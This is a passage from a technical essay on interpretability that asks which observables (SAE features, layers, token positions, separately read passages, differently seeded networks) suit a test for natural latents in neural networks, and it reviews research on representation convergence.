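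On artificial data built from known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. This test favoured the blocks, because the data followed the model they assume. On the vision model DINOv3, the blocks described activations more compactly than SAEs did. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, Fel and colleagues found that a single block captured curves at every angle, whereas earlier work had found a separate neuron for each range of angles. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a companion article by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports that blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely used more than about four.

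Blocks suit the theory of natural latents better than single features. Rotating the directions in a block by any $Q$ leaves the activation unchanged if the coefficients are rotated to match, because $z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$. As with a whole layer, this rotation doesn't matter if the block is one observable, but it does if each direction is a separate one. Two dictionaries could therefore differ in every direction and still give the same observables, as long as their blocks span the same subspaces.

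Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost never recur individually still span similar subspaces from one seed to the next. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. They also kept finding the plane, but each of the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole activation space, so its recurrence doesn't show that an experimenter could divide it into the same small blocks each time.

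Researchers must also choose the number and size of the blocks, much as they choose width. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves part of this choice to training, using a penalty that lets each block's effective dimension shrink to fit its feature. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide the groups. This may make the groups more coherent, but they can't then be neutral observables in a test of whether networks learn objects. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe any such tool as a hypothesis about how a network organises its representations, and they doubt that block sparsity is the right hypothesis everywhere.

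Even perfectly stable blocks would make the original difficulty worse. If one block contains everything about the days of the week, no other block needs to contain any of that information, and the dependence between the seven day features falls inside a single observable. Features and blocks are more useful as candidates for $\Lambda$, with observables taken from elsewhere.

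## Should token positions or layers be the observables?

Layers and token positions are two candidates for the observables. The architecture defines both, so using them doesn't require training a dictionary or choosing groups.

### Two layers always pass

Let $X_1$ be the full state of one layer of a transformer, meaning its residual stream at every token position, and let $X_2$ be the full state of a later layer. The network computes $X_2$ from $X_1$ alone, so $X_2 = f(X_1)$ for some function $f$.

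Now propose $X_2$ itself as the latent. Each observable determines it, $X_1$ by way of $f$. Given $\Lambda = X_2$, the second observable no longer varies, so it shares nothing with the first:

$$H(X_2 \mid X_1) = 0, \qquad I(X_1; X_2 \mid X_2) = 0$$

The architecture makes the later layer a function of the earlier one, so the later layer is an exact natural latent, and the only one up to relabelling. The same is true of any data paired with a function of that data. The result doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights also passes the test.

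A third layer, $X_3 = g(X_2)$, makes the test harder to pass. Mediation now requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent given $\Lambda$. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, this is possible only if $\Lambda$ also determines $X_2$. By redundancy, $X_3$ determines $\Lambda$. So an exact natural latent exists only if the last layer keeps all the information in the middle one, and in that case $X_3$ is the latent.

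For approximate latents, the mediation error of such a chain works out as $H(X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(X_3 \mid \Lambda)$, which gives

$$H(X_2 \mid X_3) \le \epsilon_{med} + \epsilon_{red}$$

The two errors must add up to at least the amount of information that the last step discards. The test therefore penalizes discarding information, which abstraction requires, and a classifier that discarded nothing would pass. Suppose the middle layer of an image classifier identifies each MNIST training image, and the last layer holds only the digit. The classifier is supposed to discard the rest, but the errors then total at least 12.6 bits, the difference between the information needed to identify an image and the information needed to identify its digit.

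Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard left-to-right transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final states, so in exact arithmetic it discards no information about the prompt. The squared distance between the two final states is a real-analytic function of the weights (a very smooth kind of function), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random initialisation has probability zero of hitting. Some choice of weights separates the prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Gradient descent can't give the set where the distance is zero positive probability, so the result still holds after training.

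They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 20-token prompts from GPT-2's activations every time.

The final state depends on the prompt only through the layers before it, so the full state of every layer must identify the prompt. The identity of the input is then an exact natural latent over any number of layers, before or after training, as with the MNIST images.

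### What survives a long chain

Once the experimenter adds noise or bins the activations, layers can lose information, so it makes sense to ask which information lasts. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) addresses this question for Markov chains, sequences $M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

Information about $M_1$ can only fall from one step to the next. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off (provided it was finite to start with), and from then on each step passes on nearly everything it receives. Two neighbouring variables contain exactly the same information about $M_1$ only if there are functions with

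$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1, and these functions carry all of that information. For example, if the $M_n$ are snapshots of a box of gas at successive times, chaos eventually destroys everything except conserved quantities such as the energy and the number of molecules.

The equality may hold only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, each with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, then throws the original away and does the same with every new piece. The average length changes with each generation, but by less and less, because there are more pieces each time. The total variance of the drift is $\sigma^2(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = \sigma^2$, so the average stays within about $\sigma$ of the original length, however many generations pass.

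The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary through which distant parts of a system interact, though people sometimes take it to show that the summary is small. A chain that copies a million bits without error satisfies the theorem, and its conserved quantity is all million bits. One commenter found the mathematics close to a tautology, because the function $f_n$ is the conditional distribution of $M_1$ given $M_n$, and the rest says that one can't keep losing information forever. That seems fair. In the gas, the summary is small because of chaos, which isn't part of the theorem. In a language model without added noise, the conserved quantity from the first layer onwards is the whole text.

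Real networks also have few layers. If the MNIST classifier loses its 12.6 bits over ten layers, it loses an average of 1.26 bits per layer, and the loss needn't level off before the last layer.

Wentworth and Lorell describe a finite version. Suppose that over $T$ steps, one part of a chain's state almost certainly stays the same while the chain thoroughly scrambles the rest. That part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state $T$ steps later. This could apply to an early and a late layer if something scrambled the rest of the network's state. A network has no chaos or randomness of its own, so the experimenter has to add noise, and the noise level then determines what counts as conserved.

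### Abstraction, or only storage?

Even a small conserved quantity may be of no interest. The residual stream is a running sum, so a value added to it stays there unless a later block cancels it. For example, if the stream keeps a record of each input token, we can recover from any layer whether that token's vocabulary index is even. This fact about the index is perfectly redundant across depth, but nobody would call it a concept.

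In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers to test how many layers a feature stays active for. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread across the layers in five Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small.

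Across 10 million tokens, a typical feature was active at many different layers. The variance in layer for one feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features pooled. But for any one token, a feature was mostly active at a single layer, and its variance in layer was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's variance across all tokens. The same overall pattern held after a learned map translated each layer into something closer to the final layer's coordinates.

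If the observables are one feature's strengths at different layers, redundancy usually fails, because a feature that is off at one layer may be on at another. The information may still be present where the feature is off. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, and the residual stream grows as blocks add to it, so a feature carried forward at the same strength can drop out of the top 32 because others have grown.

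The opposite approach is to subtract whatever the earlier layer predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from one chosen layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on the remainder

$$r = X_2 - A X_1 - c$$

In both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the map alone explained a large share of the later layer's variance. Much of what two layers have in common is therefore information that the residual stream carries forward with little change.

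The new SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance in Pythia's activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved behaviour better in Gemma, where replacing several layers with their reconstructions in a single run raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia they preserved behaviour better only with at least 160 active features per token, and ordinary SAEs usually did better in a test of removing a misleading attribute.

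Replacing $X_2$ with the remainder $r$ doesn't fix the layer test, because $r$ is still a function of $X_1$ and so is still an exact natural latent. With linear probes the result reverses, because least squares leaves $r$ uncorrelated with $X_1$, and linear readouts of the two therefore can't both track the same concept. The remainder is better suited to finding where in the network a concept first appears.

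### Later positions contain the earlier text

Token positions look more like the separated chunks of gas. A document's topic is like the gas's temperature, since a reader can infer it from almost any paragraph, and different paragraphs seem to give separate evidence about it.

But attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, so the states at different positions are not separate. Each position ends the text up to that point, so the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to it, and its final state identifies all the text so far. Let $X_1$ be the state at one position and $X_2$ the state at a later one. Then $X_2$ determines $X_1$, and $X_1$ is an exact natural latent for the same reason that the later layer was.

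The topic fails mediation badly. Poduval and colleagues report a loss of 2.26 for the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which is about 3.3 bits per token. By that estimate, 100 tokens of text hold roughly 330 bits. If there are 16 equally likely topics, the topic accounts for at most 4 of those bits, and the two states still share the rest.

With three positions, even the trivial latent no longer qualifies. The argument about three layers applies with the order reversed, so the first position would have to determine the middle one, which it can't do because its activations are computed without the text in between. If the first two positions are ten tokens apart, the errors total at least about 33 bits for any latent.

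### Neighbouring and distant positions

Neighbouring positions overlap the most and also share local grammar. For example, the word "the" makes a noun more likely nearby whatever the topic. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this local information from the rest in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that a text has high-level variables that change slowly and low-level ones that change from token to token. Their training objective pushes 20% of an SAE's features to take similar values on adjacent tokens of one text and different values on other texts.

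On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, probes on these SAEs identified the subject of an exam question much better than probes on ordinary SAEs, and identified parts of speech about as well. This makes the features good candidates for $\Lambda$. It is weak evidence that neighbouring positions are good observables, because the SAEs were trained to make those features agree across neighbouring positions. A feature can also satisfy the training objective by encoding anything that distinguishes one text from another, including a phrase that attention has copied forward. Probes on these SAEs were in fact also better than probes on ordinary SAEs at identifying which individual question a token came from.

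Moving the positions further apart weakens the dependence. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between standardised activations a given number of tokens apart. This correlation fell with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, SAE features also stayed active for longer runs of tokens in deeper layers. Most of this growth in run length disappeared when they shuffled the positions within each text, so it can't be fully explained by deeper features being active more often.

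Persistent features contribute directly to the correlation. Removing the direction of one persistent feature lowered the correlation within its run by 3% to 13%, while removing a briefly active feature lowered it by at most 0.7%.

Their synthetic experiment traces the agreement between positions to hidden variables that nearby tokens share. They trained a small transformer on 32-token strings generated from a tree of hidden variables, each governing a block of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. The correlation between positions fell in steps, at the distances where these blocks ended. This looks like good evidence for using positions as observables, because the model had found the variables that generated the data.

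However, at one layer, positions 5 to 7 encoded the hidden variable behind tokens 1 to 4. They got it through attention, because a different variable governs their own tokens. These positions hold copies of one summary, unlike two chunks of gas, which each contain their own evidence of the temperature. Before training, the correlation between positions in this model was the same at every distance, because attention averaged almost evenly over the shared context. Distant positions can therefore agree before a model has learned anything.

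Distance between tokens is also a weak protection in principle, because the later state can still contain the earlier text after a gap of 1000 tokens.

### Passages that the network reads separately

The overlap disappears if the experimenter takes two passages $T_1$ and $T_2$ from one document and runs the network on each alone. The observables are the final states, $X_1 = f(T_1)$ and $X_2 = f(T_2)$. Attention can no longer copy anything from one passage to the other, so whatever the states share, the passages share too. Processing each passage separately can't create dependence, which gives

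$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le I(T_1; T_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

If the topic mediates between the passages, it also mediates between the states.

There is some reason to expect the tokens in a document to be roughly independent given its topic. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) start from de Finetti's theorem, which says that a sequence whose probability doesn't depend on its order behaves like independent draws from a hidden distribution. Word order matters for grammar, but they argue that ignoring it is a reasonable first assumption for topics. They found that language models' representations encode the topics behind both synthetic and natural documents.

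As a simple case, suppose a document is equally likely to be about medicine or law. Most words reveal nothing about which. A few "telling" words each point to the right subject 80% of the time, independently given the topic. Mediation then holds exactly, and the redundancy error depends on how many telling words each passage contains:

| Telling words per passage | Uncertainty left about the topic |
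|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits |
| 20 | 0.006 bits |

If each passage contains 20 words that indicate the topic, and the network's state preserves that evidence, the topic is a very good natural latent. This depends on the two topics being clearly distinct. If documents mixed medicine and law in every possible proportion, the exact proportion would behave like the bias of Carol's coin, and no finite passage would determine it.

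Real passages share more than their topic. Suppose two passages mention the same patient, whose name is drawn uniformly from 1000 names, independently of the topic. Given the topic, the passages still share about 10 bits, so the topic alone fails mediation by that amount, and the natural latent is the topic together with the name. The topic's error grows with passage length. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information shared by the two halves of a text, in old books and in Wikipedia. That information grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens, even though the information shared by two single tokens falls as they move apart.

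For any latent,

$$\epsilon_{med} \ge I(X_1; X_2) - H(\Lambda)$$

so if the growth continues, a topic with a fixed number of bits eventually fails by any margin. For example, at an exponent of 0.5, a text four times as long has halves that share twice as much. Leaving a gap between the passages should remove some of this, such as sentences that run across the boundary. It won't remove names, style or the plot of a novel. A test over long passages would probably find a latent that describes the particular document, of which the topic is only a small part.

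A second difficulty is that, with separate passages, the result of the exact test does not depend on the network. Each state $X_i$ identifies its passage $T_i$, so replacing $T_i$ with $X_i$ recodes each observable separately and invertibly, which leaves both conditions unchanged. Any exact natural latent over the states is therefore also a natural latent over the passages, and an untrained network gives the same result as a trained one.

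As with whole layers, the network affects the result only if the experimenter limits how the states are read, and it is then useful to compare the trained network with an untrained copy. If a simple probe recovers the topic from either passage in the trained network but not in the untrained copy, training has made the topic easier to read. Comparing neighbouring or distant positions in a single run gives weaker evidence for this, because a probe may succeed at the later position by reading copied text.

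### Patches of an image

In vision networks, patches play the same role as token positions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, where each small patch of the bicycle reveals its colour. A patch of sky doesn't, so the experimenter must either accept a large redundancy error or choose only patches on the bicycle. Choosing those patches requires already knowing which pixels belong to the bicycle.

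In a convolutional network, activations at distant positions depend on separate pixels in early layers and on shared pixels in deeper ones. If each activation is computed from a 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the layer below, two activations centred 50 pixels apart first depend on a common pixel at layer 25, or by layer 5 if every layer also halves the resolution. In a vision transformer, every patch can usually attend to every other from the first block, so the overlap begins immediately and runs in both directions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether such networks preserve their whole input, so the exact results for language models may not carry over.

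Cropping two patches and running the network on each separately removes the overlap, as it does for text. The test is probably less reliable for images, though, because a passage is still ordinary text, while a small crop may look very unlike the whole images the network trained on. A poor result could then mean that the network doesn't represent the bicycle's colour consistently, or only that it handles crops badly.

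## Should whole networks trained from different seeds be the observables?

Neurons, features, token positions and layers are all parts of one network. An experimenter could instead train two networks from different seeds and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be all the activations of the first and second network, respectively. Invertibly recoding a single observable changes neither condition, so the basis each network used would no longer matter. This also looks like a direct test of convergence, the claim that separate learners arrive at the same concepts.

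The observables have to be random variables, though, so the experimenter has to choose what varies. They can fix the two networks and draw inputs at random, or draw whole training runs at random. These two experiments have different natural latents.

### Random inputs

Two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ given the same input $S$ produce $X_1 = f_1(S)$ and $X_2 = f_2(S)$. As with the layers of a single network, the input mediates exactly between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Its redundancy error for each network is $H(S \mid X_i)$, the information about the input that the network discards. If neither network discards any, the input is again a trivial natural latent, and the only exact one.

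Discarding a little information doesn't change much. If each network discards at most 0.1 bits, the central theorem implies that any latent that mediates exactly must determine the input to within 0.2 bits. A concept like "contains a tree" is far less detailed than that. Two language models reading the same text meet this condition, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their final states identify the whole prompt.

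The test is more informative when the networks discard different things. Suppose the input is three independent fair bits $(a, b, c)$, and the first network keeps $(a, b)$ while the second keeps $(b, c)$. Then $b$ is an exact natural latent. The whole input still mediates between the networks, but it fails the redundancy condition by one bit because each network discards one of the three bits.

The result depends on the data as well as the networks. If $a$ and $c$ agree 90% of the time, the networks share about 0.53 bits of information that $b$ doesn't explain, even though neither network keeps both $a$ and $c$. If $a$ and $c$ always agree, the natural latent is $a$ and $b$ together.

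The result also depends on how many networks the experimenter includes. If the bits are again independent and a third network keeps $(a, c)$, every pair of networks shares one bit, but no bit is in all three. Only a constant is then exactly redundant, and its mediation error is three bits, so no exact natural latent exists.

### Random training runs

Suppose the observables are two whole networks trained from different seeds. Let $D$ be the training data and everything else the two runs share, such as the architecture and the training algorithm. If the seeds are independent, the networks are independent given $D$, so $D$ mediates exactly between them. The remaining question is how much we can infer about $D$ from each network.

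If $D$ never changes, the networks are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. This is true even if every run learns the concept of a tree, because what all runs share doesn't distinguish one run from another.

So $D$ has to vary too. Suppose each pair of networks trains on text in one of 16 equally likely languages, and an experimenter can tell the language from either finished network, so the latent has 4 bits. If both networks train on the same files, and those files repeat a random 20-bit serial number that both networks memorise, the latent grows to 24 bits. If they train on separate files in the same language, and each network's files have their own random serial number, the latent is just the 4-bit language.

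The latent in the first experiment is a property of an input, such as whether an image contains a tree. When whole networks are the observables, the latent is a set of facts about the world that both networks learned. This is arguably closer to the hypothesis's claim about minds, but testing it takes a lot of compute because each pair of networks provides only one sample, and all networks trained on the same dataset share a single draw of $D$, however many seeds are used. Published comparisons of networks mostly vary the inputs and repeat the measurement on a small number of networks, so they bear mainly on the first experiment.

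### Which maps between networks count?

The central theorem allows any function from one latent to another. But an experimenter comparing real networks has to search a limited class of functions, and choosing that class reintroduces the choice of basis.

For example, suppose one network holds two independent Gaussian values $(u, v)$ with equal variance. The table shows which kinds of map would recover them exactly from a second network.

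| Second network holds | Reordering | Rotation or reflection | Linear map | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(v, u)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $((u-v)/\sqrt2,\ (u+v)/\sqrt2)$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $(u, 10v)$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| $(u, v^3)$ | no | no | no | yes |

All four versions contain the same information, so mediation and redundancy can't distinguish them. If we allow only reorderings, we again assume that neurons are the right variables. If we allow rotations, we assume that distances between activations are meaningful, although they depend on how each neuron is scaled. Linear maps require a concept to be linearly readable in both networks. If we allow any map, one exists between any two networks whose activations determine their input, including untrained networks.

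### Nine seeds and a rotation

The residual stream is a natural place to try rotations, because the architecture doesn't favour any of its directions. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m with different seeds. McCann also trained several copies of a toy two-layer transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, on strings of nested brackets of three kinds (a Dyck language). The toy model outputs how deeply each bracket is nested and whether the string has been valid so far.

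McCann trained an SAE on one network's residual stream and applied it to another's. He scored it by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. On Pythia, the average score ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the third block onwards. He then fitted a single rotation between the two networks' activations on the same text,

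$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \|A_2 O - A_1\|_F$$

where the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the activations, $O$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this rotation, the same SAE scored 0.85 to 0.99. In the toy model the score rose from below zero to at least 0.97, and it recovered almost as well in copies that shared no input or output weights.

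This supports treating the whole stream as one observable, but it is weaker evidence that the networks have the same features. In the toy model, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without any of its features meaning the same thing in both networks. A more direct check is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, a large improvement but still far from a match.

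McCann also argues that $R$ is a uniformly random rotation. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. For any rotation of $d$ coordinates,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

and random rotations have a trace near zero, which gives $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. The other piece is that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. But a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, passes both tests without being random at all. McCann rules out reorderings like this one, because the nearest reordering is 29.6 away from $R$, barely closer than the identity. Other structured rotations remain possible.

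Another of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on networks from different seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the networks' bases were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among about 4000 directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs shared their starting weights and many directions barely moved during training, in which case we can learn little about the networks from the matches.

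The steering results are also weaker than they first appear. Experimenters add a steering vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. McCann made each vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on a contrasting set. In toy models that shared frozen output weights, a vector for nesting depth worked about equally well in every copy. A vector for suppressing the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in other copies. A third, for closing brackets, reduced accuracy in other copies at a strength that had no effect in the original.

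On Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original seed's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change in predictions but not its direction, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the other networks. The obvious next step is to rotate each vector before adding it. McCann's summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, still lists the benefit of doing so as a prediction and notes that nobody had tested the rotation account on models with ten billion parameters or more.

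### Looking for what networks share

Instead of fitting a map after training an SAE, an experimenter can train one dictionary on several networks at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each network $i$ has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of feature strengths $Z$:

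$$Z = \text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

At each training step, a randomly chosen network supplies $Z$, and each of the three decoders uses it to reconstruct its own network's activations. This resembles a search for a natural latent. Any network must be able to supply $Z$, which favours redundancy, and $Z$ must account for all the networks' activations, which favours mediation. But the training objective doesn't directly penalise dependence that remains between the networks given $Z$.

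More than 1000 of the 6144 features were active about equally often in all three networks. But a feature could be active on 1% of image patches in each network and never on the same patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature active in one network was active in all three on the same patch. This happened 50% to 80% of the time for roughly the 100 most important features, but the average was about 27% for DINOv2 and 33% to 34% for the other two networks.

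These measurements used images held out from training, and each encoder takes input only from its own network, so the agreement reflects information that the networks share. The choice of features is less independent, because the training objective rewards shared ones. Only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a close match in an SAE trained on one of the networks alone. Some features were active almost exclusively in one network, such as DINOv2's features for converging perspective lines.

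In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) took SAEs trained separately on two language models, paired features that were active on the same tokens, and tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA, which measures how well linear combinations of coordinates correlate between the models, gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above chance.

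The gap between the two scores shows how much the measured similarity depends on which maps the experimenter allows. Both scores also cover only a minority of feature pairs, usually about 20%, because Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. The models in each comparison also used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

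In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) used linear regression to predict each principal component of one vision network's activations from the activations of others. In 20 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, most components were nearly unpredictable, but a small subset was predictable from every other network. The pattern was similar across 19 architectures and across nine training tasks, and it held when they matched components one to one. This result is consistent with the small share of neurons that recur between language models.

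Untrained networks also had some widely shared components, because random filters respond to regularities in natural images. So comparing trained networks with untrained copies is as important across networks as it is within a single network.

### Similar by more than chance

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known claim about convergence between networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or type of data. Much of the evidence comes from giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image, an experimenter finds the ten other images with the closest activations, does the same for its caption, and counts how many neighbours the two lists share. The overlap rose with the capability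 of the models.

Giving one network an image and the other its caption avoids the shared-input latent, because the networks no longer receive the same input. But if each network preserves its whole input, the exact natural latent is just whatever the image and caption have in common, as with separately read passages of text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later examined how much of the similarity was due to chance and identified two ways that larger networks can appear more similar. The first is width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score, compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two networks, and it doesn't fall to zero when the networks are unrelated. For independent Gaussian noise with $d$ coordinates and $n$ inputs, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1024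 and 0.8 at 4096. Neighbour agreement has a chance level of about 1% at any width.

The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which image goes with which caption, recomputing the highest score each time, and taking the 95th percentile $\tau$ as a threshold. The calibrated score is

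$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or even on local distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes performance as linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour agreement.

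In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the two measures being compared differ in two ways. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they constructed a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After calibration, this measure also generally rose with capability.

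However, their global measure is largely local. A minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. This may partly explain why the tree measure and the neighbour measure had a rank correlation of 0.968.

Their result on distances is more convincing. You et al. kept the shared links but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. Under a mild penalty, both measures stayed above 80% of their original value. Under a strict one, where a 1% difference reduces a link's weight by about 63%, they fell to about 6% of their original value, and the upward trend with capability flattened.

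Natural latents don't depend on distances, so two networks could share one even if every distance differed between them. Neighbour agreement is evidence that the networks share information, but it doesn't produce a variable $\Lambda$ to test for mediation. Calibration by shuffling only shows whether two networks agree more than they would on unrelated inputs, and two untrained networks given the same images could easily pass.

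### Are the networks independent witnesses?

Many of these networks had similar training data, and some had the same architecture, so their agreement might reflect those similarities instead of anything about the world. In the language example, for instance, the serial number becomes part of the natural latent because both networks memorise it. A mistake repeated across the web could likewise become part of the natural latent of two language models.

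In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small networks on datasets with a controlled overlap. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted CKA rose from 0.45 with no images in common to 0.57 with identical data. Most of the similarity was present without any shared examples. This is good evidence against the worry about memorised details, though the scores weren't calibrated against chance. It doesn't rule out similarity due to habits common to the whole collection, such as how photographers frame their subjects, because both datasets came from the same source.

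The training task had a larger effect. Li and colleagues made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then trained pairs of networks on the same images but varied the labels. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, the fitted CKA was close to zero. When both learned to name the shape, digit and colour, it was about 0.65. So shared data and a shared architecture were not enough to make the networks similar, and the shared task could explain much of the agreement elsewhere.

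A better answer is to vary the networks' architectures and tasks. Chen and Bonner found components shared across networks that differed in both, and compared the networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The components that trained networks shared most widely were also the ones brain activity predicted best. The shared components of untrained networks matched the brain much less well. Brains differ from these networks in both structure and experience, so this is some of the strongest evidence that the agreement isn't just a product of shared training.

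Scientific models give a more mixed result. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models given text descriptions of molecules and models given the positions of atoms had significantly aligned representations of small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best model.

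But on familiar kinds of material, models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly and gave very similar representations that left out important chemical information. High similarity can therefore mean that networks have left out the same information, so a test should also report how many bits the shared latent holds.

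Adding networks trained on different data would exclude some accidental details of a shared dataset. If a third network's training data didn't contain the serial number, that network couldn't determine it, so the number would no longer be redundant. But a network trained on data without trees would exclude the concept of a tree in the same way. The experimenter has to decide which networks have enough relevant training data to include, and that decision partly determines which concepts can pass the test.

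## Should the observables lie outside the network, in the data?

Only parts of the data fit the central theorem's setting, in which agents explain a shared world with their own latents. If an experimenter uses patches of an image or chunks of a physical system as observables, the network provides only candidates for $\Lambda$.

Wentworth prefers observables that lie in the data. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), one of his yearly research plans, he argues that researchers who treat neurons or directions in activation space as the natural units of representation are choosing whatever is easy to measure. He takes polysemantic neurons as a sign that they chose badly. He thinks nobody can say much about how a network represents patterns in the world without first knowing what kinds of patterns there are.

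### Finding what each patch depends on

A generative image network turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$. Researchers usually call $z$ the latent vector, but we call it the code to avoid confusion with $\Lambda$. Many of these networks draw their codes from a standard Gaussian and are trained to produce images that resemble the training data. A generator therefore has a built-in source of randomness, unlike a classifier.

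If we change the code by a small amount $\delta$, each pixel changes by roughly a weighted sum of the entries of $\delta$. The Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix of these weights, with a row for each pixel and a column for each entry of the code, so the image changes by approximately $J\delta$.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks $J$ into simple parts. It finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ among the codes and matching perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ among the images. A small step along $v_i$ moves the image along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ times as far. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and for any small step

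$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \langle \delta, v_i\rangle^2$$

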